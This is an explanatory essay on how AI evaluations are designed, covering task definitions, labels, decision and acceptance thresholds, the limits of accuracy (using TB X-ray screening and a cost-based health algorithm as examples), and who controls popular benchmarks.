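# Who sets the tasks, criteria and thresholds in AI evaluation, and can accuracy establish safety?

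## What is decided before an AI model gets a score?

AI evaluation is the practice of measuring how an AI system behaves, so that people can decide whether and how to use it. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) also counts a system's effects on society among the things to measure. The result is usually a score, such as the percentage of exam questions a model answers correctly. Whether the system is a chatbot taking a chemistry exam or the software of a driverless car, somebody first has to decide what it should do, on which inputs, which answers are right, and how many right answers are enough. Each of these decisions can change the score, or what it means, while the model stays the same.

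Medical screening illustrates the decisions made before a model gets a score. In this example, a health service X-rays the chests of 10,000 adults to find people who have tuberculosis (TB) without knowing it, and a model reads the images. Of these adults, 100 have TB. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such software since 2021. *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the part of WHO's guideline that gives the reasons for the recommendation, covers most of the choices that follow.

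### The problem, the data and the labels

The health service begins by choosing a problem, here undetected TB. It could have chosen lung disease in general. WHO listed as a drawback the software's inability to report other lung conditions, which a human reader might notice on the same image. Under a TB-only definition, a person with a lung tumour and no TB counts as healthy, and a model that sends that person home is correct. A task definition specifies what the model must do, on which inputs, and what counts as doing it. For the health service, the task might be to decide from a frontal digital chest X-ray of someone aged 15 or over whether that person should go on to a laboratory test for TB.

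The health service's goal is fewer deaths and fewer infections. It cannot measure those from a folder of images, so it uses a proxy, usually how often the model flags people whose TB a laboratory has confirmed. Evaluators of frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability, have even less choice about using proxies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of a worry that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Nobody will test that by making one, so evaluators score the model's answers to biology questions or measure how much planning time it saves a volunteer in an imagined scenario. CSET describes such metrics as imperfect proxies.

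The test data must also be chosen before a model is scored. International standards bodies define some of the terms. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines test data as the data used to assess a finished model, and says they must not overlap with the training data. WHO also wanted the test X-rays to come from a population representative of the intended use and to be inaccessible to developers. The choice of population can change the score considerably. Scott (2025) tested TB software in community screening and measured how well it ranked ill people above well ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The software scored 0.85 among HIV-negative people and 0.76 among people living with HIV, so a test set with few HIV-positive people would have given it a better score than one with many.

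Each X-ray also needs a label, the answer that the evaluators will treat as correct. The labels together are called the ground truth, although ISO/IEC note in their definition that a label need not correspond to the real-world value. For TB, the evaluations that WHO reviewed took their labels from microbiological tests, so "100 people are ill" means that 100 people would test positive in a laboratory. The analysis excluded patients whom a doctor had diagnosed on clinical signs alone and those with TB only outside the lungs, and WHO cautioned that its recommendation may not apply to them. Other fields have no laboratory test to supply the labels. Burden and colleagues found evaluations that score outputs against a written rubric or users' preferences, and some that have no reference answer at all.

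### Four outcomes and one percentage

The TB model gives each image an abnormality score. The health service picks a decision threshold, the score above which a person goes on to the laboratory test, and everyone then falls into one of four groups. An ill person whom the model flags is a hit, and an ill person whom it passes over is a miss. A well person whom it flags is a false alarm, and a well person whom it leaves alone is a correct pass. (Textbooks call these true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.)

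Suppose that at the chosen threshold the model flags 90 of the 100 people with TB and does not flag 6,930 of the 9,900 people without it. Its sensitivity, the share of people with TB that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of people without TB that it does not flag, is 70%. The model therefore produces 10 misses and 2,970 false alarms. Of the 3,060 people it flags, only 90, or about 3%, have TB.

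That last figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of tested people who are ill, which here is 1%. WHO puts TB prevalence below 5% in screening populations and at 10–20% in triage, where people have come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors. If 1,500 of the 10,000 were ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 1,350 hits and 2,550 false alarms, and about 35% of the flagged people would be ill. Even a much better test can produce mostly false alarms when a disease is rare. In a worked example from CAUL OER Collective's *10.3 Diagnostic test ‘accuracy’*, a test is right about 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If it is used on 100,000 people, of whom 100 are sick, it produces 99 hits and 999 false alarms, so a person who tests positive has a 9% chance of being sick.

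All of this still has to become a number that people can compare, and that takes a metric, a rule for turning outcomes into a score. (A dataset and a metric that together stand for a task make a benchmark.) The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of outputs that match the ground truth:

accuracy = (hits + correct passes) / everyone tested

The health service's model has an accuracy of (90 + 6,930) / 10,000, or 70.2%. If the health service raises the threshold, the model will flag only the most abnormal images. The middle row below shows the results if it then finds 60 of the ill people and raises a false alarm for 5% of the well. In the bottom row, the threshold is so high that the model flags no one.

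| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 2,970 | 6,930 | 90% | 70% | 70.2% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 495 | 9,405 | 60% | 95% | 94.65% |
| Never flags | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

Accuracy rises as the model finds fewer patients, and it is highest when the model finds none. Labelling everyone "no TB" without examining them would also be 99% accurate. The formula is sound, but it counts every person equally, and 99 in 100 of these people are well. Google uses the same 99% example in its machine-learning course and advises against using accuracy when one class is rare.

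Evaluators also choose which metric to use. Benchmarks typically average over all test items, as Burden and colleagues note, while tests for dangerous behaviour often look for the worst case that anyone can provoke. A model can do very well on average and badly in the worst case.

Whoever runs the software also sets the decision threshold. WHO's evaluation set each product to the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity and then compared its specificity with that of human readers. A clinic could set a higher or lower threshold, depending on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. It can't simply copy another clinic's threshold, because the Stop TB Partnership warns that no single threshold gives the same results across products, versions of one product, or uses. A score of 30 on one product does not indicate the same likelihood of TB as a score of 30 on another. Some programmes therefore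 work out their own thresholds. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a project in Tondo, Manila, which sent people for sputum testing if they scored above the threshold.

### Passing and failing

A score becomes a verdict only when someone sets an acceptance threshold, the level of performance or risk that a system must meet before anyone approves or releases it. In the TB case, evaluators have used more than one. For its 2021 recommendation, WHO compared the software with human readers, found that their ranges of sensitivity and specificity overlapped substantially, and concluded that the software was accurate by that standard. Its panel added that the readers in the studies were probably more skilled than the general practitioners who read X-rays in many clinics, so the comparison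 may have understated how well the software would do against those practitioners. Scott instead applied a fixed target from a WHO profile for screening tests, sensitivity above 90% and specificity above 70%, and the software did not meet it in community screening. Differences in the people tested may partly explain why the verdicts differed, but the thresholds were also different.

The metric used for the pass mark matters just as much. If the health service had required 95% accuracy, it would have rejected the model in the top row of the table, which is right at the edge of WHO's numerical target, and approved the one that never flags anyone.

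People set pass marks and revise them. WHO (2025) published new target profiles for TB screening tests in August of that year, after discussions with experts and modelling of what new tests might achieve and cost. The previous profiles dated from 2014.

Someone also has to decide what follows from the result. Six TB products met WHO's performance standards in 2025, after an outside foundation tested them on an independent platform and a WHO advisory group reviewed the findings. According to the announcement, reprinted as EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), the exercise was meant to guide countries and funders. In a draft specification for manufacturers who want a place on its list of prequalified devices, WHO (2024) states that it will remove products that do not comply. But software that misses a target need not be useless. In Scott's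 study, giving laboratory tests only to people the software had flagged cut the cost of each case found and treated by 20–53% compared with giving them to everyone, but it also found fewer cases. People still have to decide whether the lower cost justifies finding fewer cases, because they can't settle that with a metric.

### The model and its surroundings

The table describes the model, not what happens to the 90 people counted as hits. They still need a laboratory test before treatment, so they have to give a sample, the laboratory has to process it, and someone has to reach them with the result. If a third of the 90 never give a sample, the programme tests only 60 of the 100 ill people, though the model's sensitivity is still 90%.

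Engineers separate the evaluation of a model from the evaluation of the system that contains it. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) defines model evaluation as assessing a model against preset criteria or general benchmarks. System evaluation also covers the other software, tools, guardrails and users, and includes an assessment of risk and wider effects. In the paper's parking example, testing the object-recognition model does not by itself show that an automated car is safe, because the car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

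CSET similarly distinguishes between whether a language model is capable of something and whether it is useful to a person who wants to do harm. Testing usefulness requires human participants, who are hard to standardise. CSET cites a January 2024 RAND study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely than access to a language model to affect their success.

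The scope of an evaluation can also determine who is responsible for which evidence. In its draft specification, WHO asks manufacturers to show that their software detects TB consistently when the intended user operates it correctly. WHO leaves it to health ministries and programme managers to establish, through separate studies, whether the software benefits patients in a particular country.

### Hazard, risk and safety

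Safety engineers have terms for the steps between an error, such as a missed finding on an X-ray, and an injury. Many of these terms come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which explains how to address safety when drafting technical standards.

Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Guide 51 defines a hazard as any potential source of harm. Software engineers often use the word more narrowly to mean a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surrounding conditions, and this definition is more useful for AI. An infectious person who goes home with a clear result and no follow-up planned is in a hazardous situation. Whether harm follows depends on factors not included in the model's input, such as who shares that person's bedroom and whether the person sees a doctor within the week if their cough worsens. Risk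 combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on exposure to the hazard and on the chances of avoiding or limiting the damage.

Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, classifies a model's accuracy as reliability and treats safety as a property of whole systems, a distinction that needs a separate argument.

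Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Some risk remains in any product, so ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to think, as many people do, that "safe" means protected from every hazard. They advise against using the word as a label, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". A risk is tolerable when people accept its level in a given context, based on society's current values. ISO/IEC also let cost-effectiveness and technical feasibility influence that level, and want it reviewed as technology improves.

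The engineering definition of safety also includes an acceptance threshold that somebody has to set. For TB software, WHO's advisers, Scott's research team and a screening project in Manila each made or applied some of the choices behind a score, for people who mostly had no part in them. Who has the authority to make such choices, and where does it come from? Once they have all been made, what can we conclude about a model's safety if it scores well?

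## Who makes these decisions for the benchmarks in use today?

For tuberculosis software, a public health body published the target and compared products against it. No single body does this for general-purpose models. The people who build a benchmark choose its questions and correct answers, and AI companies and researchers then decide whether to use it. This arrangement formed over about sixty years, partly by accident.

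### From punched cards to prize money

Around 1960, several American laboratories were working on machines to read handwritten characters. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell whose was best. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and stored the resulting 1,800 characters on punched cards. They then tested other people's methods on these characters. One method, which its inventors had reported as 78.4% accurate, scored 19.6%.

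Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman posted them for the cost of reproduction and shipping. He warned that a proper standard ought to be better thought out and more complete than his data, but researchers used the data as one anyway. Bledsoe, one of the inventors of the method that had done badly, trained it on the handwriting of 40 of the writers and tested it on the other 10. This was probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data.

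The US government later made shared tests a condition of funding. In the 1960s DARPA, the US military's research agency, had given AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions, and disappointing results helped to cause a funding shortage in the 1970s. Funding resumed in 1986 under a DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, who introduced the Common Task Framework. Laboratories worked on precisely defined tasks, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, made the test data and scored the systems. NIST had already been evaluating fingerprint identification systems since the late 1960s. Some researchers complained that the arrangement was like "being in first grade again", but funders no longer had to take a laboratory's word for its progress. Scores came to make a laboratory's claims easier to believe, and some laboratories joined the tests without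 any DARPA money.

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, set the terms of a competition by offering $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. It released 100 million customer ratings for teams to use. A team led by AT&T researchers won in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms and needed more engineering than the extra accuracy seemed to justify. By then Netflix had also begun streaming films, and what people watched had become more useful to it than the star ratings on which it had based the task three years earlier.

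### Who controls which choice

Many people can now influence a benchmark score, as the history of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, shows. Its creators chose the subjects, and the final set was 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. They found annotators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and wanted people with at least a doctorate. They said they wanted to help researchers study how to supervise a model whose answers are hard to check. AI companies instead used it when announcing new models, and it was the most popular benchmark among Western companies doing so in 2025, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026).

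Companies choose which results to announce and what to call them. LiveCodeBench was built to test programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues studied presented it as a programming test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have all cited it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Firms that sell data and expert labour influence who writes the questions and who labels the answers. Scale AI, for example, produced *Humanity's Last Exam* with the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The workers have much less say. They follow the client's instructions, and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites research suggesting that their labels tend to reflect the client's views more than their own.

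Funders decide which tests get built. Evaluation groups run other people's benchmarks as well as their own, and they control the test conditions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* gives the example of the prompt that describes the task to the model, and says there are so many such choices that any two scores are hard to compare.

Government institutes can take control of the test data, as NIST did in the 1980s. NIST began doing so again in August 2026, with a programme in which developers run their models on hidden data inside a sealed-off testing environment. The first tasks are in image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to Bordoloi (2026), outside organisations can submit their own datasets, so NIST does not have to devise every task itself.

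### How few people decide

The best historical evidence on concentration comes from *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), which counted 43,140 uses of datasets in machine-learning papers and credited each dataset to the institution of its last-named author. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the uses. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when papers draw equally on every institution's datasets and 1 when they all draw on one institution's, had risen above 0.80.

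Some of this is harmless. Researchers need to work on the same data for a while to learn whether a benchmark is good, and only a few organisations hold data such as medical records or the driving logs of automated cars. But the choice of funder can still matter. Four of the eight datasets most used in face recognition were funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and Koch and colleagues point out that such funders may weigh privacy differently from the people in the photographs.

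*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) reviews the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks that ask a model questions and check its answers. Thirteen of the papers had a co-author from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, and eight had one from the University of Washington. All but one of the benchmarks were in English only. Human annotators worked on 29 of the benchmarks. For 17 of these, the paper gave no information about who the annotators were, and none of the papers gave the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity.

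In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions taken from Google searches, the United States made up 56% of the identifiable place names. Kraft and colleagues could not test statistically whether American authorship explained this, because the papers gave so little information about the people involved.

Industry has since overtaken universities in creating benchmarks. Baack and colleagues collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 AI developers featured when announcing models in 2025, and looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked.

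| Benchmarks | Authors in industry | Authors in academia |
|---|---|---|
| All 231 | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| Those published in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Those published in 2025 and used by Western developers | 64.5% | 27.9% |

These percentages count authors, so a benchmark with a hundred authors affects them far more than one with three. Developers had scored their own models on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly made, which is a more direct sign of control. More than half of the 36 dated from 2025, and OpenAI featured ten of its own.

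Koch's team worried that researchers were all using the same few datasets. The problem in the 2025 announcements is closer to the opposite, since 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements. Koch's team studied research papers rather than company publicity, so the two studies don't show that concentration has gone away. But a company that can pick from 231 tests, and write more, has considerable freedom to choose ones that suit its model. Outside criticism seems to limit that freedom very little. More than 60% of the mentions of *Humanity's Last Exam* came after an outside review had reported many doubtful answers in it.

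None of the 231 benchmarks measured bias, harm or safety. Developers usually report those results in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, so people who read only the announcement don't see them. The study did not cover model cards.

### Disputed scores

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from expert mathematicians. OpenAI used it in December 2024 to advertise its o3 model. According to Branford and Kraft, who draw on press reports, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the two organisations had agreed not to disclose their partnership until o3 came out. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

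Branford and Kraft call this a scandal that undermines the conditions for trustworthy evaluation. They give no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the o3 score may have been genuine. However, people who saw the score in December 2024 did not know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, so they had no reason to ask what else it had received or promised. Even flawless work by the mathematicians who wrote the problems would not remove the doubt about the score.

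After Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, Yann LeCun, the company's former chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If one version scores 80 in programming and 60 in conversation, and another scores 60 and 80, a table that takes the better figure from each will show 80 and 80. Both figures can be correct even though neither version scores 80 in both.

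Test conditions can also change a ranking even when nobody hides anything. In an invented example, model A scores 95% on a reasoning test in a setup that its developer adapted for it, but 70% in the standard setup, where model B scores 80%. B leads if only the standard setup counts, but A has the highest score if the adapted setup counts too.

The two figures measure different things, so it is hard to say which is right. A standard setup tests every model under the same conditions, though those conditions may suit one company's models better than another's. The adapted setup better shows what model A can do once engineers have worked on the software around it, but a fair comparison with model B would require the same work for B. Whoever sets the conditions can therefore decide which model comes first.

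### Is the arrangement unjust?

Branford and Kraft think that the FrontierMath and Llama 4 cases are symptoms of something larger. Their argument rests on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that a group can suffer oppression through ordinary rules and habits, without anyone intending it. They find four of Young's forms of oppression in benchmarking:

- Exploitation: researchers everywhere work to raise scores on a few tests, and the companies with the money to build products from the results collect most of the benefit.
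- Marginalisation: work that no popular benchmark measures, such as work on less widely spoken languages, brings little recognition, and researchers without expensive computers can't compete on the benchmarks that do.
- Powerlessness: a researcher may publish a new benchmark but can't make anyone adopt it, and the public has to take the scores on trust.
- Cultural imperialism: tests that reflect one group's knowledge and values pass for neutral standards.

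Branford and Kraft accept that most people who make benchmarks mean well and that no one person designed the system. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Maeve McKeown between injustice that nobody is in a position to stop and injustice that powerful agents could stop but don't. They argue that the injustice in benchmarking is the second kind, because the large AI companies could change how the field tests its models and continue to profit from the current approach.

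They anticipate the objection that benchmarks are open to all, and answer that a small university laboratory may well improve a score but usually can't turn the improvement into a product that millions of people use. They also respond to the objection that frontier research is simply expensive, arguing that the expense looks unavoidable only because the field has already defined progress as whatever the costly benchmarks measure.

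The figures on authorship and dataset use support the claim that a small group writes the influential tests. The evidence is weaker for Branford and Kraft's claim that a benchmark full of Western facts discourages companies from paying for data about the rest of the world, since such data would not raise the score. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of what companies buy or why. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a comparison with evolution, in which a trait that arose for one purpose often turns out to matter for another. They argue that ideas that score badly today may be needed later, particularly in safety research, and that a field with a single rule of selection will lose them. They want several kinds of evaluation side by side, including benchmarks.

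Defenders of shared tests can point to the punched cards, where common data revealed that a method with a reported score of 78.4% scored only 19.6%. Koch and colleagues add that shared benchmarks let poorer laboratories take part, because a richer one has already paid for the data. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues more broadly from the record that the field advanced rapidly even though researchers put test data on the internet for everyone, against statisticians' advice to keep it locked away. Even Branford and Kraft concede that science needs some shared standards and that nobody has yet found a better alternative to benchmarks. But comparability does little to justify the 63.2% of tests that only one developer used.

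A different defence is that very few people are able to write a hard enough test. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out the reasoning in a small model. The power of a question to tell leading AI models apart is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is largest when the two are equal, so a question is useless if every model gets it right or every model gets it wrong. The last term, z, rises from 0 to 1 as the question leaks into training data or developers tune their models to it, and at 1 the question has no value left.

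As c rises, the useful questions become harder, and only a shrinking group of experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that each further step in difficulty costs more than the one before. As evidence that such people are scarce, they use data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform for expert labour. They also explain why companies will spend too little on good tests. If a better benchmark would be worth $10 million to everyone who relies on it, but its maker could earn only $2 million from it, then the maker won't spend $3 million to produce it. (The sums are invented.)

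This helps explain why Epoch AI might have needed a rich backer for FrontierMath, but not why the backer had to be a company whose models would be tested on it, let alone why the public found out late. Esposito and Zhang favour public or partly public investment, independent governance and open procedures, with only the questions still in use kept secret.

Some developers also let outsiders test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has evaluated frontier models in partnership with leading American AI organisations. An outside evaluator with access can run every test on the same version of a model, which would have avoided the Llama 4 problem. But developers must agree to these partnerships, so they still have a say in whether the tests happen.

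Branford and Kraft's charge of avoidable injustice is most convincing where the remedy is cheap. Announcing who paid for a benchmark, or running the same model on every test in a table, costs a large company almost nothing, while writing harder questions takes scarce experts and a lot of money.

### What CAISI asks evaluators to do

In January 2026 CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, in which software gives the questions and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied the draft, lists three groups of recommended practices: defining what the evaluation should find out and selecting benchmarks accordingly, setting up and running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Llama 4 results show why the last two groups matter, since readers can't interpret those results without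 knowing which version of the model was used for each test.

The practices are voluntary. CAISI wrote them mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI and at outside evaluators, though it expects people who buy AI systems to benefit from clearer reports. NIST says that automated benchmarks can't meet every goal of an evaluation, and describes them as most useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money. It asked for public comments by the end of March, including on when other kinds of evaluation would work better.

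Some respondents pressed for a wider scope. Researchers at Princeton University submitted their findings on the reliability of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Civil rights groups, in a letter published by the National Fair Housing Alliance, praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and easier to reproduce, and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it.

NIST went further in August 2026 with a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the method with one-size-fits-all tests. A hospital or bank that followed it would define its own task instead of relying on a developer's choice from the 231. That would move the decision closer to where the system will be used, although patients and borrowers would still depend on the organisation to ask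 the right questions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) issued a guide to running automated evaluations in July. The guide does not cover how to build a test or how to interpret the result.

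## How do the chosen task and labels change what a high score means?

A hospital or bank that follows NIST's draft method and builds its own evaluation starts with a goal, such as helping the sickest patients or lending to people who will repay. Before a model can predict who is "sickest", someone has to decide what the word means and find data on it. Data scientists use the term "problem formulation" for turning a loose goal into a quantity that a model can predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) argues that whether a project is fair often depends as much on this step as on the finished model.

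### From a goal to a quantity

One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American company and watched colleagues formulate a problem. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

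The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it was the person's salary, and others whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the person. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had financed, so there was too little data to train a model. The team turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for only about 10% of its leads, and only as rough ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the task became predicting whether someone's credit score was above 500.

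Each step was reasonable, but "a good lead" and "a credit score above 500" are quite different. The models did little better than chance on people near the cut-off, and the company halted the project. If the models had worked, high accuracy would have shown only that they could predict whether a person's credit score was above 500.

The change of task also affected who might get a loan. Under the original plan, CarCorp would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to lend, so almost everyone would have had some chance. Under the credit-score plan, people below 500 might never have heard from a dealer. But the original plan would have copied the dealers' past preferences, including their prejudices, while the credit-score plan might have brought dealers customers they used to ignore. Passi and Barocas don't say which plan was fairer, because that depends on whether widening access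 to loans matters more than correcting old biases. Nobody at the company debated this question, and the available data and the price of buying more influenced the choice far more.

Testing often fails to reveal a bad choice of target, because the test labels usually come from the same source as the training labels. Passi and Barocas give the example of policing, where developers use arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 burglaries, and police make 40 arrests in one and 20 in the other. A model that predicts 40 and 20 is perfectly accurate according to its labels, but anyone who reads its output as a forecast of crime will think one neighbourhood has twice as much crime as the other.

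### Cost in place of illness

The best-documented case is a commercial model that hospitals and insurers across the United States used to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. By industry estimates, they applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the model's inputs, outputs and prediction target, which outside researchers rarely get.

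The model used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors received a prompt to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. For each risk score, they compared the patients' later medical costs with how ill they were, which they measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions.

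The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

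Both findings can be true because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The gap is $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, lower trust in doctors, and how doctors perceive Black patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

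To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual later conditions, which can't be known in advance, so even a better model would be expected to raise the share by less.

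Training new models on the same data and changing only the target gave a more realistic comparison. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked in the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions. The cost model's top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic conditions model, so changing the target did make the model worse at finding expensive patients. Both models predicted either outcome reasonably well, so a hospital that looked only at predictive performance would have had little reason to care which one it bought.

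Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients at each score level had been enrolled at random.

The programme existed partly to save money, and a hospital that wanted only to find its most expensive patients could defend predicting cost. The Society of Actuaries also judged ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The count of chronic conditions is a proxy for illness too, since a clinic can record only the illnesses that patients bring to it. If Black patients see doctors less often than they need to, the count may understate how ill they are.

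The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, a new target combining predicted cost with predicted health removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure.

### Four levels of measurement

CarCorp's staff and the health-care developers chose their targets without having to write down what "quality" or "need" meant. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, want evaluators to state such definitions explicitly. They borrow a scheme from political science, where researchers have long had to measure concepts such as democracy that nobody can observe directly and people define differently.

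The table applies the scheme's four levels to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that its creators recommend for probing a model's "informal reasoning ability".

| Level | What it is | In GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that people mean by the idea | Mathematical reasoning, which educators define in several ways |
| Systematised concept | The definition that the evaluators adopt, including what they will look for | Solving word problems that need several steps of basic arithmetic |
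| Instrument | The materials and rules that produce the score | The problems, and a rule that gives a mark when the final answer matches exactly |
| Measurement | The result | The percentage of problems answered correctly |

Wallach and colleagues say that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a background concept, such as reasoning, to the instrument that measures it, without writing down a definition. With a written definition, people can debate separately whether it fits the concept and whether the instrument fits the definition. A teacher or policymaker can help decide whether solving school word problems is what we mean by reasoning without knowing any code. Judging whether the chosen problems and marking rule capture that definition takes more technical knowledge.

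A marking rule can make a score misleading even if everyone accepts the definition. Suppose a baker sells 12 rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at $2 each, and the question asks for the day's takings. The answer is $36. If only the answer is marked, a model that multiplies 12 by 3 without a valid reason earns the same mark as one that works out the number of rolls and multiplies it by the price. Some newer tests therefore score the steps as well as the answer, so they measure a different systematised concept.

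Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined GSM8K more closely. Its problems require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, and the score doesn't show which skill a failing model lacked. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator but did not include one in the benchmark, so scores can depend on whether a model is given one. Models also did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the original problems had leaked into their training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, but they are less comfortable with its use as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

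Researchers can check whether a test measures the ability it is meant to by comparing it with other tests. Its scores should agree with other good measures of the same ability (convergent validity) but not with measures of unrelated things (discriminant validity). On some maths benchmarks, scores have tracked how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the two checks to 56 benchmarks.

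Wallach and colleagues' main example is closer to safety. To measure how often a chatbot demeans social groups, evaluators might count phrases that compare a group to animals, objects or diseases. People with disabilities might then point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational". They could hardly make that objection if they were shown only finished software that outputs a number.

Some developers have told Wallach and colleagues that current tests "kind of work" and that everyone uses them anyway. The researchers answer that this is no longer good enough now that the systems are so widely used. They don't report an experiment showing that evaluators who use the four levels produce better tests, so their case rests on the examples. The health-care model is a good example because if someone had written "need means next year's spending" on a form, others would have disputed it.

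### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues also reviewed how benchmark builders in general handle these choices. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then cut them to 522. They had checked the model against human decisions on 50 papers. Then 29 experts read the 522 papers, kept 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and answered the same questions about each.

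| What the experts found | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defined what its benchmark measured | 78.2% |
| The definition was contested (of the papers that gave one) | 47.8% |
| The benchmark used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scoring relied at least partly on exact matches | 81.3% |
| The paper used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| The paper gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

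Nearly every paper had a weakness that affected construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Benchmarks for alignment, which test for qualities such as "harmlessness", often had contested definitions.

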